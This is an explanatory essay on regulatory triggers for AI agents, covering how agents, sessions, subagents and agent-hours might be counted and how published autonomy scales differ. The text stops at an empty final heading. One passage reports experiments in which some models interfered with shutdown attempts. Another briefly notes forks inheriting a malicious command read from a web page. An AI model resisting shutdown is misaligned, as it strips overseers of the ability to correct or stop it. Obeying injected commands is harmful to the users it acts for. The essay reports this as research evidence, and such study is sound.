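# Counting AI agents and grading their autonomy as triggers for regulation

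## What a regulatory trigger is and why agents are hard to fit into one

A regulatory trigger is a measured condition that brings a legal duty into force once it is met. In AI regulation, the measured quantity has mostly been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Companies now also run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions towards a goal, usually over many steps. Their spread has led to proposals for two other triggers, the number of agents running and the degree to which they act without human direction or approval. Both describe what a system does in use, which training compute does not measure. Both are also hard to measure, first because it is unclear what counts as an agent.

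### How a trigger works

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such thresholds are common outside AI, and the report gives several examples. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below the Fair Labor Standards Act's threshold for enterprise coverage and so avoid its record-keeping duties. The Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Certain factories need a permit if they emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and others need one if they emit 250 tons.

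Regulators use a bank's assets mainly as a proxy for risk, which they cannot measure directly. The California working group concedes that this approach always has a drawback. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold is all-or-nothing, so a bank with $249 billion in assets and a bank with $251 billion get different treatment though they are about equally dangerous.

Lawmakers accept that a trigger will misclassify some systems because they want a clear rule. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers who advise companies, argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation, so they want bright lines. They also think a training-compute threshold will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

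### Reporting triggers and deployment gates

How much misclassification a rule can tolerate depends on what happens when a system crosses the threshold. A reporting trigger requires a company to report information to a regulator, or to run tests and hand over the results. A deployment gate determines whether a company may put a system into use, or keep it in use at a given scale.

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10,000 agents running at once, and reasonable counting methods can give anything from half to double the true figure. A company with 7,000 agents could then report any number between 3,500 and 14,000. If the threshold is a reporting trigger, overcounting would at worst make the company file an unnecessary form. If it is a gate, the same error would shut down a lawful product. A company with 15,000 agents could benefit from the opposite error by counting 7,500 and continuing without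 review.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise lawmakers to use crude proxies only for duties that are inexpensive and easy to reverse, and to hold off on costly, hard-to-reverse duties until a better measure is available. Stricter duties should also start at a higher threshold, other things being equal. They treat training compute as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, which then determines the safeguards a developer must adopt. They make an exception for a few precautionary safeguards, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

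One existing rule has both a notification threshold and a blocking threshold. The US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, investors must notify the Treasury of certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and certain transactions involving systems above 10²⁵ are prohibited. The rule governs investment rather than deployment, but it has the same structure. Heim and Koessler would approve of the blocking threshold being a hundred times higher, but not of its using the same crude measure, training compute.

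A filter can also tolerate imprecise measurement. Heim and Koessler observed that the compute behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that the exact method of calculating it was not critical. At that pace, a twofold error shifts when a developer crosses the threshold by about six months. That is tolerable if the developer only has to file a notification, but it is a long time if the developer needs permission to operate.

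### One school trip, several agents

An everyday example helps explain the vocabulary. A school secretary asks an AI system to book a coach and a museum visit for sixty pupils in May, for under £900.

An agent consists of a model and orchestration code. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can describe a school trip but cannot book one. The orchestration code is the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a loop to run in. The tools here are a web browser, the school's email account and a payment card. The code passes the secretary's request to the model, which produces text that names a tool and an instruction for it. The code then runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and passes everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the booking is done. Each single action, such as one email to the museum, is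 a tool call, and the agent's continuous run on the secretary's behalf is a session.

Three coach firms serve the area, so the agent starts three subagents, each with its own working context, and each gets a quote from a different firm. Then the museum turns out to be nearly full on the Tuesday. The software saves the state of the work and starts a second run, called a fork, from that point. The fork plans the trip for Thursday while the first run keeps trying for Tuesday.

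The secretary would say that one agent booked the trip, but a log with a line for every run would show five: the original, three subagents and a fork. Both answers are honest. The example is plausible, since *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions agents that pass on dozens of separate tasks.

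The second candidate, autonomy, also depends on the orchestration code. With the same model, the school can set the software to wait for the secretary to click "approve" before every email and payment, or let it go ahead without her. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of the action. The paper adds that a very advanced model that only generates text has no agency, while an older, smaller one running in a loop with permission to change a database has plenty. A regulator who inspected only the model therefore could not tell how many agents will run on it or how freely they will act.

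### No agreed definition

Counting agents requires deciding whether each system is one, and nobody has settled where the boundary lies. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it continues among the leading companies. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that works through a fixed list of steps, with a model filling in the text at each one, could meet OpenAI's definition but would probably fail Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent prefer to measure "agenticness" along five dimensions, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. That suits research, which can work with differences of degree, but it does not set a cutoff for counting a system as an agent.

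Osmond and Jego compared eleven public and private frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Some of the definitions they found would produce odd counts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several subagents. The school's system would qualify because it sent three subagents to get quotes, but it would not qualify if it had contacted the coach firms one by one itself, even with the same email account and payment card.

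*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the same lack of consensus, and notes that even Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI uses only a working definition. Definitions generally agree that an agent does some independent planning and acts over several steps towards a goal the user has set. That is enough for discussing agents, but probably not for a statute that imposes penalties once the number of agents reaches a threshold, such as 10,000. Lawmakers also adopted the EU's AI Act, the most far-reaching AI law in force, before agents came into wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that a framework designed for conventional AI systems can fit agents badly.

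### Why anyone looks past training compute

The EU and California already use training compute as a trigger, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively. This avoids having to define an agent, but training compute doesn't reflect how a model is used after training. A company can run the same model as a single assistant that answers one person's questions or as tens of thousands of agents at once, and it can have staff check every action or hardly any.

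*Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing compute-threshold regimes and found that they all attach their duties to training and none to inference, the running of a model after training. That omission has become more serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as its example of a proxy going wrong. Reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, has become relatively more important, and so has inference compute, which a company can increase to get better results.

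AI companies have also been looking for other measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score of how well a model predicts text. Each company would voluntarily commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For regulating agents, loss also has the same shortcoming as training compute, because a company can know a model's loss before the model has done any work for anyone.

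One of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is how well people oversee the actions that agents take on the company's own systems. In 2024, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might combine training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. Counting agents extends that idea from a model's users to the systems that act through it.

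### Four tests for any trigger

The California working group and Heim and Koessler each list properties that a good threshold needs. Their lists overlap, and four questions cover most of what matters for agents:

1. Can anyone measure the quantity before the decision it governs?
2. Would two honest measurers get the same figure?
3. Does the figure track risk?
4. Is it costly to game?

Timing matters most for a gate, because the figure must be available before the decision. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but the results of capability tests come later, and a model's effects on the world come later still, after release. Heim and Koessler reject the number of users as an initial filter for this reason, and a count of deployed agents has the same weakness, because there are none before release. This is less of a problem when the decision concerns growth, since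 a company that runs 5,000 agents and wants to run 50,000 already has agents to count. In pollution law, the permit rule for factories addresses the timing problem by also covering those with the potential to emit above the line. A rule for agents could similarly count the number that a company's computers can support, but it would then measure computing capacity rather than deployed agents.

Even training compute is not always measured the same way. Heim and Koessler found no standard method in 2024, and they disagreed with the EU's AI Act about whether to include fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that follows pre-training. But fine-tuning then usually came to about one per cent of the pre-training figure, so including it would have changed the total very little. Counts of agents can differ much more, as in the school trip example, where the count was either one or five. Honest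 measurement also needs an outside check. The California working group cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve very little when the regulated company alone decides whether the rule covers it.

More training compute tends to mean lower loss, which tends to mean greater capability, which tends to mean greater risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk because every link in this chain is loose. Counting agents avoids the chain, but the count is also only loosely related to risk, since a thousand agents that sort holiday photographs are less worrying than one that can move a hospital's money. Autonomy seems more closely tied to harm because it removes the person who might have caught a mistake, yet an agent that needs no approval can do little damage if it has no permissions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025)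 describes the general problem: regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor indicator of risk, while statistics on use after release may be much more informative but difficult to obtain.

The best argument for training compute as a trigger is that gaming it makes the product worse, since a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a weaker model. Some may accept that, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn foresee developers who stop training just short of the line and release a more error-prone model as a result. With agents, avoiding the rule can involve almost no sacrifice. The school's software could collect its three quotes one after another in a single run, without subagents. The count would fall from five to two, and the software would still book the coach, perhaps a few minutes later. Adding an "approve" button that the secretary clicks without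 reading would lower the autonomy grade just as easily.

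## What counts as one agent: instances, forks, subagents and parallel sessions

The school that booked a trip could honestly report one agent or five. An organisation that uses agents all day has many more figures to choose from. Suppose a firm's 40 employees all use one agent product. In an eight-hour day, each employee opens three one-hour sessions, one at a time, and each session starts four subagents that run for 15 minutes. Every row of the table describes that day.

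| Unit | The firm's figure | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent product | 1 | The firm, or the platform that stores the product's settings |
| Responsible user | 40 | The firm, from its staff accounts |
| Session | 120 | Whoever runs the orchestration code |
| Working context | 600 | Whoever runs the orchestration code |
| Copy of the model on a server | Unknown to the firm | The company that runs the servers |
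| Tool call | 12,000, if each context makes 20 | Whoever runs the orchestration code, and the owners of outside tools in part |
| Agent-hour | 240 | Anyone with start and stop times for every context |
| Agents running, on average | 30 | The same |
| Agents running, at peak | Up to 200 | The same |

The 600 contexts are the 120 main runs plus 480 subagents. A law with a threshold of 100 agents would cover this firm if it counted sessions, contexts or the peak, but not if it counted products, users or the average.

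### Products, users and sessions

Products are the easiest unit to count before release, because they exist before anyone uses them. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the guide to a service that hosts agents for other companies, uses "agent" for a saved combination of model, instructions and tools, and "session" for a running instance. By those definitions, the firm has one agent and would still have one if it hired 4,000 more people. The nearest unit in EU law, the AI system, is similar. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act has no legal category of agent and regulates AI systems whatever their design.

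A count of products can also be very large but a poor measure of activity. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an article sponsored by Google, reports that US defence staff created over 40,000 custom agents in the first week of a Google tool and have since deployed more than half a million. An agent that someone tried once and forgot presumably adds as much to that total as one that runs every day.

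Counting the people or firms responsible for agents gives a regulator someone to hold to account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identity, tying every action by an AI to a human principal, much as banks must tie transactions to identifiable customers. This count leaves out scale, since an employee with three agents counts the same as one with three thousand. A provider also sees accounts rather than people, so it may count a person with two accounts twice, or a whole department sharing one account once.

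Counting sessions comes closer to measuring actual use, but a one-minute session counts as much as a ten-hour one, and the total depends on how the end of a session is defined. The software company UiPath, in *Getting started*, treats a conversation as a single run until it ends or "idles out", so an employee who goes to lunch and then carries on could produce two runs. Session counts also leave out subagents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of telemetry from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but could not detect the subagents inside a session. The same method would count an average of 15 running agents at the firm instead of 30, and a peak of 40 instead of 200.

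### Working contexts

A working context is the text available to one run of the model: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. A count of contexts includes subagents. On Anthropic's hosted service, as described in *Multiagent orchestration*, each agent in a session has its own conversation history, but all of them share the same files and stored credentials. The 600 contexts are therefore separate, though the five agents in any one session can overwrite each other's files and log in to the same accounts.

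Philosophers who ask which part of an AI system might have a mind have proposed a similar unit. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, prefer the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation.

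When software switches models partway through a conversation, Chalmers would still count one individual, while Beckmann and Butlin would count one for each model. If the firm's software moved every context from a fast model to a slower one halfway through, Chalmers would count 600 and Beckmann and Butlin 1,200. A regulator would do better to follow Chalmers here, because the switch adds no new line of work.

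There may be no single right unit. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels at which to count, and Beckmann and Butlin interpret this to mean that the right level varies with the context. That suits regulation, where the unit can depend on the purpose of the rule. A regulator also does not need to decide whether any of these units has a mind.

The host of an agent can count contexts exactly. According to Anthropic's *Reference* for its hosted service, the event log records when each thread (Anthropic's name for a context) starts, runs, goes idle, retries after an error and ends. OpenAI likewise lets developers list the subagents of a session. But many companies write their own orchestration code and buy only model responses, so they have to keep their own records. Their supplier cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same agent.

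### Why a copy of a model is not an agent

"Copies" of an AI may mean contexts or copies of the model loaded onto servers. The number of contexts has no fixed relation to the number of loaded copies.

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights. These do not change while the model answers questions, so they store nothing about a particular user's task. Each session has its own text and the intermediate results the model has computed from it. As Beckmann and Butlin describe, each of the model's attention heads computes a key and a value for every token (a word or piece of a word). The key marks what kind of information is there, and the value holds the information. The server stores these pairs in a cache. When the model produces a later token, it compares a query with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best.

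One copy of a model can serve many sessions at once without mixing them up, because the server can keep a separate cache for each conversation while applying the same weights to all of them, often in a single batch. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for things like a web page to load or a test to finish, and the server can work on other sessions in the meantime. Conversely, one conversation can run on several copies of the model. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from Chalmers in which a company processes one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California.

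The firm's 200 agents at peak might therefore share one copy of the model with other customers, or be spread across dozens of copies. The company that runs the servers knows how many copies it has loaded, which is useful for judging capacity. Estimating the number of agents from inference compute also requires assuming how much compute each agent uses.

### Agent-hours, averages and Little's law

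Agent-hours are the total time that all contexts spend running. The firm's 120 main runs last an hour each, which makes 120 agent-hours. Its 480 subagents last 15 minutes each, which adds another 120, for a total of 240.

The average number running follows from Little's law, a result in the mathematics of queues that John Little proved in 1961:

average number running = start rate × average duration

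The firm starts 600 contexts in eight hours, and they run for a total of 240 hours, so an average of 240 ÷ 8 = 30 agents run at once. This average doesn't depend on how the starts are spaced or how much the durations vary, as long as every run begins and ends within the eight hours.

An average depends on the period it covers. The same 240 agent-hours average 30 agents over an eight-hour working day but 10 over a full 24 hours. A law that set a threshold for average concurrency without fixing the period would let companies lower their average by including nights and weekends.

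Little's law can also convert a limit on how fast sessions start into a limit on how many run at once. Anthropic allows each customer organisation 300 requests a minute to create sessions and other resources. If a customer used all of them to start one-hour sessions, 18,000 sessions would eventually be running at once. Each session can have up to 25 subagents, which would bring the total to 468,000 contexts, including each session's main one. Spending limits would stop nearly every customer long before that. The count still depends heavily on the unit, since the same customer would have 18,000 agents if each session counted as one and 26 times as many if each context did.

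Timing changes the peak but not the average. The firm reaches a peak of 200 agents only if all 40 employees have a session open and all the sessions are running their four subagents at the same moment. If each session ran its subagents one after another, two agents per session would run at a time, and the peak could not exceed 80. If the firm also spread its sessions evenly over the day, 15 would be open at once and the peak would be 30, the same as the average. The total is 240 agent-hours in all three cases.

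The number of sessions a person runs at once can peak far above its typical level. Jellyfish Research found that 84% of Claude Code users never had more than two sessions active at once over a 30-day period, while 4.7% reached four or more. These heaviest users still spent over 80% of their active time with a single session, and only 3.9% with four or more. The figures cover one product and leave out subagents, but they suggest that a rule based on peaks would often classify people by a small part of what they do. Anthropic's internal count of about 30,000 agents is likewise hard to interpret without knowing whether it is an average or a peak, and whether it includes subagents.

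### Forks, retries and sleeping agents

vabruzzo, the developer of a small tool for replaying agent sessions, explains that a fork keeps the whole earlier conversation but gives a fresh response. Arbel and colleagues ask which of two such copies is the original, and what happens if each inherits a different part of the earlier agent's memory. The answers matter for deciding which copy is bound by an earlier promise, but they don't change a count, because there is one run before the split and two after it.

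A log can count the history shared by an agent and its fork twice. Suppose an agent works for an hour, and after 40 minutes software forks it into a second run that lasts 20 minutes. The total is 80 minutes of agent time, but counting the first 40 minutes in both runs would give 120.

vLLM's *Agentic sessions grow through reuse and branching*, from the makers of widely used software for running models, explains that a subagent may either fork its parent's context or start fresh. Each counts as one context, but the risks differ. If the parent has misread an instruction or read a web page containing a malicious command, every fork inherits the problem. A fresh subagent has only the task its parent wrote for it. A useful log would therefore record where each context came from.

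Subagents can also be mistaken for retries. Many dashboards count several files for one task as repeated attempts by the user. *F 001 claude retries are subagents*, by the developer sg4tech, examines 262 Claude session files. Of these files, 88 were main sessions and 156 were subagents, so such dashboards would have reported many retries that never happened. Counting every file as a separate main session would have given about three times the true number.

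A sensible rule would treat an automatic retry as part of the same run if it continues in the same context, and as a new run if it starts with an empty one. Anthropic's log already allows this, since it marks a thread that hits a temporary error as "rescheduled" and keeps it open. Measuring in agent-hours makes the distinction less important, because three ten-minute attempts total half an agent-hour whether they count as one run or three.

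Sleeping agents are harder to count because it is unclear whether agent-hours should include idle time. According to Lens's *What Is an Agent-Hour?*, the company charges for a managed agent for as long as it exists, because a scheduled task or a message could wake it at any time, but charges for desktop tools only while they are active. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that a session is running, measured to the millisecond, and nothing while it is idle, according to TrueFoundry's *claude managed agents pricing*. An agent that wakes every two hours and works for one minute would use 24 agent-hours a day by Lens's method for managed agents, 120 times the 0.2 it would use if only running time counted.

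Anthropic also counts agents differently for different purposes. Its cap of 25 subagents per session includes idle ones, but its billing excludes idle time. The cap excludes agents in a "workflow", a program that an agent writes to run many other agents in the background. A regulator who counted this way would miss some of the largest jobs.

Even the firm's 240 agent-hours depend on how idle time is counted. On Anthropic's service, a subagent that has finished its task stays available until someone archives it. If the subagents started at the beginning of each session and stayed available until the end, counting all the time that agents existed would give 600 agent-hours. A stricter rule might exclude the main run while it waited 15 minutes for its subagents, which would give 210. Counting only active time seems better for measuring activity, but a regulator would still want a separate list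 of idle agents, since they can all resume work at the same time.

### Shared memory and chains of companies

Some agents keep a memory that outlasts any single conversation. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for persistent identity, the test software writes an agent's identity to a private store once and then opens 32 fresh conversations that all use that store. Changes to the store carry over from one conversation to the next, but the dialogue does not. This setup has one installed agent with 32 contexts.

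Shared memory can also spread mistakes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and stored memories and edits the memories so that agents improve. If a false entry enters the shared memory, every later session that reads it may repeat the error. Contexts remain the better unit for measuring activity, but a count of contexts alone would not distinguish 32 conversations that share one memory from 32 unrelated ones.

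*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise AI characters, leaves open whether separate memories and plans make simultaneous runs different agents. It notes that ordinary users feel able to recognise Claude without answering that question. Regulators can similarly record which contexts share a memory without deciding whether they are the same agent.

Chains of agents that cross company borders raise a different problem, because each company may see only part of the chain. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks Claude to speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model, sends out small agents based on the Chinese model Qwen, and coordinates with Amazon's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the chain has connected the house to a defence contractor's network.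 By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and no company will acknowledge the instance of Claude that approved the connection.

Even a simple chain of agents can be miscounted. Suppose a firm's agent sends a request to a supplier's agent, which starts three subagents. The firm's log shows one agent and one tool call, and the supplier's log shows four agents. To reach the correct total of five, each company must count only the agents whose orchestration code it runs. If the company that provides the model also reports them, all five appear twice. Nannini and colleagues note that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may be different companies with different legal duties, so a law would have to specify which one must count the agents.

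### Which unit suits which risk

The risk of correlated failure comes from agents that share a flaw. Suppose each of the firm's 200 agents at peak has a 1% chance of making a certain serious mistake. The expected number of mistakes is two, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten agents fail together is below one in 100,000, but if they are perfectly linked, there is a 1% chance that all 200 fail at once. To measure this risk, a regulator would therefore need the peak number of agents that share a model, instructions or memory. Ten thousand agents of one design could pose a greater risk of correlated failure than ten thousand spread across a hundred designs.

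Tool calls are the most direct unit for measuring the volume of actions, but reading a file and making a payment each count as one call, and a single command can delete a thousand files. Agent-hours are a rougher measure and become less accurate as models get faster. If the firm's agents made the same 12,000 tool calls in half the time, its total would fall from 240 agent-hours to 120 even though they did just as much. A threshold in agent-hours would therefore become more lenient each year unless lawmakers revised it.

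The risk that many copies will act together is the hardest to express as a number. It depends on whether the copies can communicate and whether they have the same goals. A regulator can observe the first. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes subagents, which report back to a main agent, from "agent teams", whose members share a task list and message each other. A regulator could count the contexts running at the same time that can exchange messages or edit the same files.

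The second condition is "thick" identity, which Arbel and colleagues define as sorting AI systems into units with stable and coherent goals. They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. But the law must treat them as one if each is content as long as either succeeds.

There is a little evidence on how models regard their copies. In experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer from this that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The inference is shaky because the models were also told that they would never run again, which may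 have made shutdown seem more serious for reasons unrelated to copies.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss a "model-persona" view, which would tie copies even more closely together. On this view, a single "helpful assistant" mind could be present in every server that runs a given model, so the firm's 600 contexts might amount to one individual. They regard the lack of shared memories and intentions as the main objection. That lack is also a practical obstacle to any joint plan, although copies with the same tendencies could still act alike without communicating.

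Arbel and colleagues propose letting market incentives sort AI systems into countable units. Each unit would be an "A-corp," a legal entity owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could own property and be sued, and its official acts would carry digital certificates. Because the AI managers would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go broke. Arbel and colleagues predict that each surviving A-corp would eventually behave like a single agent, but the market they describe doesn't exist yet. Even if they are right, the number of A-corps would measure how many separate interests there were, not how many agents were at work, since one A-corp could run ten thousand contexts.

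### Agent-hours or peak concurrency

Agent-hours have two practical advantages as a trigger. They can be added up across departments and companies, and they change little when someone divides the same work differently. If the school collected its quotes one at a time, its agents would still spend about as long on the work. But agent-hours don't show how many agents run at once. If a thousand agents all start at nine o'clock and work for one minute a day, they use fewer than 17 agent-hours, which is an average of 0.7 agents running over 24 hours.

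Peak concurrency catches that case, and it is an upper limit on how many agents can go wrong at once. A host can also enforce a limit on it in advance by refusing to start another agent, as Anthropic already does with its cap on subagents. But peaks from different firms can't simply be added together. If one firm reaches 200 agents in the morning and another reaches 200 in the afternoon, their combined peak may be far below 400, and a regulator can't work it out from the two reports. The peak also depends on the measuring interval. If the firm ran its subagents one after another, a counter that checked every second would never record more than 80 agents, while one that counted every agent active within the same hour could still report 200.

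A rule about the overall scale of agent use would therefore work best with active agent-hours, counted per context. A rule about simultaneous failure would work best with the peak number of agents active in a fixed interval, grouped by what they share. Both measures require start and stop times for every context, including subagents. A hosting service like Anthropic's already logs these times, but a company that runs its own orchestration code has them only if it chose to keep them.

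## What the autonomy scales measure and where they disagree

A log of start and stop times shows how many agents ran, but not how freely they acted. A trigger based on autonomy needs a grade for that, and researchers have published several scales for assigning one. Most have five or six levels, but the levels aren't interchangeable because the scales measure different things. Some grade what an agent can do, while others grade what its owner allows, how much is left for a person to do, or how wide a range of work the agent covers.

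Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort their own agents by risk, describes that scale as the start of a line of work that led to the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. Those levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. Several scales for AI agents borrow from these levels.

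### Grading by what is left for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. It names each level after the user's remaining role. To show how the levels differ, it uses a hypothetical agent that has the same model and tools and receives the same request at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

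- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a page when the user asks.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The two agree on a plan and divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over.
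- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a signature for a consequential step.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent works alone until it has finished the report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

An agent can have a high autonomy grade and still be able to do little. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

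The "user" in this scheme may also be another AI. Suppose the school's main agent had checked every email its three subagents wrote to the coach firms. Each subagent would get a low autonomy grade, even if the secretary never saw the emails. A regulator interested in human oversight would therefore have to grade the whole system rather than each working context.

### Grading by the range of tasks

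*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving scale directly. An A.0 system can act only as its principal (whoever it works for) dictates. An A.1 system automates a single task. An A.2 system handles a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control. An A.3 system does most tasks by itself and needs input on critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. An A.5 system has no oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the system is contained, limited and reliably aligned with people's aims.

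On one autonomy scale, ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, got A.2, and a Waymo self-driving car got A.4. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a web browser both got A.3. A trigger based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo and Claude alike, though AlphaGo can affect nothing beyond a game.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore add grades for efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy measures how much an agent can change its surroundings. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For any other agent, their table amounts to a sum: one to three points for the extent of its impact, plus zero if it acts in a simulation, one if it acts through people, or two if it acts directly on the physical world. AlphaGo scores 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 3, and Waymo scores 4.

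These categories fit software agents awkwardly. The middle one requires a person to turn the agent's output into a real effect, and the top one covers tangible objects, so an agent that deletes a company's customer database belongs in neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the middle category but noted that it could also act more directly through computer operations. A four-part profile is more informative than a single level, but lawmakers would still have to decide which combinations trigger a duty.

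### Capability, permission and liability

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) grades capability and autonomy separately. Its autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent, as Lassiter and Bent describe it. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people choose the level and may choose a low one for a very capable system.

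The level names can mislead anyone who compares the scales, because "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of Morris's scheme but to the user at level 3 of Feng's. Morris and colleagues also use "agent" only for level 5, whereas Feng and colleagues apply it to every system they grade.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, go further and give permission a scale of its own. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the framework for its internal reviews. Capability runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation, much like a plant manager. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

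- **A1:** the agent does single tasks when a person calls it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** it carries out multi-step work under supervision. Each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other safeguard.
- **A4:** people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps.
- **A5:** people set only the policies, and the agent makes operational decisions by itself.

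A system's autonomy level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then lower the autonomy level if the risk is too high. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rated it C4 but permitted only A3, because a badly judged repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 work, but the company limits it to giving advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

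This ceiling leads to a disagreement with Feng's scale. Feng and colleagues grade an agent by how much it involves its user, so the calculator program that runs all day unsupervised would be near the top of their scale. Zheng and colleagues would probably rate it C1 and permit only A1. Feng's grade describes how a system works, while Zheng's permitted level states what its owner should allow. A regulator could use either, but a company's report of its permitted levels would not show how its agents actually ran.

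*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fifth scale, intended to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It follows the example of British law on automated vehicles. Each level combines how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can use. *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies eight agent platforms, adapts the levels into short definitions. At level 1, every action needs an explicit instruction. At level 2, the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one. At level 3, it acts within a predefined scope. At level 4, it carries out complex goals from start to finish, and at level 5, it runs continuously without human oversight.

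Users would carry most of the liability at the low levels, with more of it shifting to developers at the high ones. Soder and colleagues are inconsistent about where this shift begins. Their summary puts level 3 in the transition towards developers, but their main text leaves liability at that level with users. They want both sides to keep some liability, because users with none at level 5 might deploy agents carelessly. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to measure the levels in practice.

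Mirsky's (2025) scale has an unusual requirement for level 3, in the middle of the scale. As *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains, an agent must be able to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents studied in that paper sent emails, ran commands and managed files without help, but the paper puts them at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise their limits and hand over control. A rule that imposed more duties at level 3 would therefore be stricter with an agent that asks for help when it needs it than with one that carries on regardless.

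### One coding agent on every scale

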